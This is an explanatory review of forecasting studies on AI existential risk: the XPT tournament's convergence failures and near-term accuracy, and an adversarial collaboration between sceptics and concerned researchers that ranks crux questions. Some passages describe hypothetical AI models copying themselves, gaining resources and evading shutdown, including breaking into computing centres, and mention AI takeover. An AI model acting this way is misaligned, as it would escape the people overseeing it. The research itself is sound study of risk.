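Discussion seems to have had more effect on forecasts of the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment. According to one participant's summary of the results, the AI experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, which brought the groups much closer together. It may have helped that participants could show each other past costs and their trend. But very few experts may have been involved. On a companion question about the amount of computing, 33 superforecasters, 2 AI experts and 5 other experts gave forecasts, and Karger says there was too little data to study convergence on the short-run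 questions. The final medians for 2024 were fairly close, at $35 million for superforecasters and $65 million for experts, but by September of that year Karger expected both to prove too low.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, attribute the stalemate to how long it will take to learn the answers. People have a reason to look for their own mistakes when they will soon find out whether they were right, but when any embarrassment is decades away, they can look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

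The same data also fit a more charitable reading. Someone who expects AI progress to be exponential should, without any bias, agree with a sceptic about the next two years and disagree sharply about the next fifty. Karger made much the same point in the interview, saying that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. Overestimating how worried other people are is still a mistake, but it concerns their views rather than AI itself.

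Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. Karger suggests that participants differ in how fragile they think the world is, and an argument about AI might not change that belief.

Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters, with about 51% leaving before the end compared with 19%. That left 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, according to a footnote to the 2025 paper reproduced in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the study's two versions. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of them remained to persuade 72 superforecasters. Karger calls dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but he guesses that the people who stopped answering would not have changed much anyway.

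The remaining explanations rest on what participants and organisers remember. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent and others childish. Some exchanges stalled when an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk and a superforecaster replied that a philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. One expert remembers persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by pointing out things they had missed. If so, others must have lowered theirs, because the superforecasters' median fell.

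One participant blamed the written, asynchronous threads and wanted calls to explore disagreements in more depth. Another recalled that by the time superforecasters met experts, everyone had been participating for months and the rules no longer required anyone to post. In another person's team, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. These complaints are believable, but the Good Judgment Project's teams also talked in writing on a website, so the written format can't be the only problem. Members of those teams could post a news story that nearly settled a question, but no such story existed for questions about 2100.

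The tournament's 59 questions also spread participants' attention thinly, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of them. One superforecaster thought that discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks, out of nearly three months, and would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human level. Karger now agrees that there were too many questions, although later debates confined to AI risk also produced little agreement.

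Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. This is plausible because each side spent its first team stage with its own members. The 2025 paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, raises the related concern that forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and that people find it harder to abandon a position they have taken in public. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, team members could share their reasons without revealing their forecasts.

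The complaint that reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink is the least convincing explanation of the stalemate. Pressure to match the crowd should have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together, and it shouldn't have affected people's own estimates, which weren't rewarded. However, the participant who made the complaint described the rule as scoring people's own forecasts, so some participants may have misunderstood it and moved their answers towards what they thought their peers would say.

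### Anchors and outside criticism

The Unjournal published two outside reviews of the study, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers' concerns included bias from dropout, the choice of experts, the lack of training and the method of combining forecasts. They also thought the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly. Those intervals show how far a median might shift with a different sample of participants, but not how unsure each participant was.

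The reviewers also asked whether displaying earlier forecasts had anchored people's answers. The background material on AI risk listed seven previous estimates, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median started at 6%. This doesn't show that the estimates anchored them, since they may have held similar views already, but a separate survey of the public suggests that presentation can have a very large effect. Several hundred people first gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. After the institute showed them the probabilities of some known rare events, their median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. The experts' median fell by half over four months in the tournament. However, several of the survey's respondents chose the lowest number on offer, and by 2024 the institute had not tried the list of rare events on experts or superforecasters.

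### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers (the count presumably treats each date as a separate question). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen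 or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules.

On AI, everyone was too low. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
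| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts forecast AI progress clearly better than superforecasters did, but the two groups tied overall. Climate technology may be part of the reason. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. For example, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

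Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of forecasters to the 84th. There were weak signs that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. The improvement in accuracy comes from aggregating forecasts and doesn't require participants to discuss them. Comparing the median of the first private forecasts with the median of the final ones would come closer to testing the effect of discussion, but too few people gave both on the short-run questions.

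Short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates deserve more trust, which was another thing the institute had hoped to learn. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, so weighting forecasters by their records, as the Good Judgment Project did, would probably change the figures for AI extinction very little.

Across the four AI results in the table, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Taking a median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. Discussion could reduce it, but only if the forecasters who don't share the error persuade the rest.

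The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

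## Structured debates between people worried and sceptical about AI risk

Some readers of the XPT results blamed the debate itself for how few people changed their minds. They suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the main arguments for worry, or that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more hours per person and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which each side had to state the other's view fairly and help find evidence that could change both sides' minds.

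### Twenty-two people and one question

The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give probabilities above 10%. Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output under $1 trillion a year.

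Most discussion took place in writing, as in the XPT. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges turned combative. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

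### Small changes with mixed causes

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes closed a fifth of the gap between the medians in percentage points, but only about 7% of it on a logarithmic scale. The sceptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. Another of the six went from 65% to 55% and attributed the change to the project, because the forum and the forecasting questions had made an AI takeover without immediate extinction seem more likely.

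Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher, which is the herding that critics of group forecasting worry about. Another, who had started at one in 100 million, guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. This person then realised that the current forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten. Talking had improved their reasoning, but the change made no practical difference to the gap between the two groups.

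Like the XPT, the project had no comparison group that read the same material without debating it. The sceptics had also already taken part in one long debate about AI and ended it with risk estimates below 1%, so the organisers had in effect selected people whom discussion had not persuaded.

### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues organise their findings around four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which readers of the XPT had proposed, is that participants engaged too little, were unsuitable or failed to understand the other side.

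At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote that sceptics think that killing everyone is hard, that extinction would take many separate steps, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both groups listed fast progress, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

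The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an important argument, that human survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that this argument came first on the concerned group's own list. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. The report's executive summary calls the evidence against this explanation moderate, while its conclusion calls it strong. Moderate seems right, since people can list an argument without understanding it well.

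Scientists in adversarial collaborations don't often report a simple change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, participants reported updating their beliefs in about 34% of answers, reported no update in 24%, and said it was complicated in 41%. Those scientists had new data from their joint studies, while the people debating AI risk had only each other's arguments and the news.

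### What a crux is worth

A second explanation is that the groups expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened, and this would be visible in their answers to a good crux question.

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate each one's value of information (VOI), which is how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate. Let U be the catastrophe and C a "yes" on the crux. Then

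$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big)+P(\text{not }C)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not }C),P(U)\big)$$

$$D(p,q)=p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks the crux could equally well go either way. A yes would raise their estimate to 30%, and a no would lower it to 10%. The two values of D are 0.012 and 0.016, so the VOI is their average, 0.014. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person. The crux is therefore worth about 6.5% of the oracle, even though it would move the estimate by half in either direction. Small percentages on this scale can describe quite useful questions.

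Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The table shows each group's median probability of a "yes" by 2030, followed by its median probability of existential catastrophe after a yes and after a no. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not be exactly consistent.

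| Crux | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
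| Two major powers are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The alignment researchers' opinions were 2.4% as informative as the oracle for the median concerned participant and uninformative for the median sceptic. This probably reflects more than deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. Members of the Good Judgment Project's teams could learn whom to trust from questions that had already closed, but nobody in this debate had a track record on existential catastrophe.

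Several popular topics, including faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems before release, were worth nothing to the median person in either group.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The question with the most power to bring the sides together was whether METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do all three things in the table's first row. Some version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

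Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, who have the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the chance of a yes at 15%. Yael puts them at 22.9% and 31.5%. A yes would take Yael to 30.5% and a no to 19.4%, while Blake would stay near 0.2% either way. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 percentage points or shrink to about 19. Weighting the two cases by a compromise probability of 22% reduces their expected disagreement by 5.35% on a logarithmic measure. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The report gives 21.5, apparently because it applies the logarithmic percentage to the raw gap.)

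Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, must still average 22.9%, for the same reason that the sceptic on the call had to raise a forecast they expected to raise later. The two sides are expected to converge because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and if Blake is right, Yael will probably have to lower their estimate. A near-term question can narrow the percentage-point gap in a long-term dispute like this one only if the two sides also disagree about the near term, and in the XPT they often didn't.

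The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%. But the two groups differ greatly in how much they expect the sceptics to be surprised. If the concerned group's probability of a yes on the evaluators question is right, the median sceptic stands to learn about 120 times as much from that question as the sceptics expect.

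All of this assumes that people know how they would react, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. One question was about two AI disasters, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk to 37%. When the group spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median fell to 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would barely affect their estimates, but several later lowered theirs because policymakers had started paying attention.

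### Reading the answers

One mathematics question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. According to the groups' conditional forecasts, such a result would do little to resolve their disagreement, because it would make the concerned group only slightly less worried and barely change the sceptics' views.

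The question about evaluators could resolve yes at any time. A no would narrow the gap, but it can't come before the deadline of 31 December 2030. A yes might also be hard to interpret. Evading deactivation could mean automatically restarting copies on other machines or breaking into secured computing centres, which is far harder. A sceptic who imagines the first and a concerned person who imagines the second would react differently to the same announcement.

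### More agreement about the next thousand years

The third explanation, different expectations about the long run, has better support. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy such systems widely.

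At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average wellbeing below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The gap between the groups narrows mostly because the outcome is defined more broadly, rather than because the period is longer. The final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Broadening the outcome but keeping the same date reduces that to less than five, and extending the date to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. This agreement isn't evidence that debate works, because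 the survey didn't measure whether anyone's answers had changed.

The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would be a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. People could therefore still disagree about the risk even if such growth occurred.

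### Where the burden of proof lies

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about more than AI. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and multiplied the probabilities of the many steps that extinction would require. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and did the same for the many things that would have to go right for people to survive. Each method gives a low probability to the outcome the other side treats as the default, so two people can accept most of the same facts and still make very different forecasts.

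Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to supply a theory, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them, and that it is a bad sign if an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The project can't settle this because it examined participants' reasoning on only one topic.

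### Eleven people on each side

The sample is the study's most obvious weakness. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned participants. These participants probably represent one intellectual community better than they represent AI experts in general. The organisers also chose both groups for their opposing views, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is weak evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters usually are.

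Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants to see how much the ranking of cruxes depended on who happened to take part. A few top questions kept their high rank, but the order of many others was mostly noise. They also warn that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods, and little evidence about how accurate conditional forecasts are.

### Longer debates, interviews and surveys

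The institute has asked whether future debates would go better with fewer people who work well together, helped by research staff. It also suggests meeting in person and continuing for longer. These ideas all rest on the assumption that more intensive discussion might still succeed, although 80 hours each had moved the median sceptic's forecast by 0.02 percentage points.

Finding good questions may not require a debate. In the institute's Conditional Trees project, researchers developed cruxes through structured interviews with experts, and eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts on them. The average question for 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = .025). However, the panel was very small, and the comparison did not include cruxes from the 2023 debate.

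In the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, technical and non-technical experts answer repeated surveys about AI progress, including how well slow, moderate and rapid scenarios will describe the world at the end of 2030. The surveys can track how opinions change as evidence arrives, which an eight-week debate could barely do, but they can't show whether discussion would have made those opinions more accurate.
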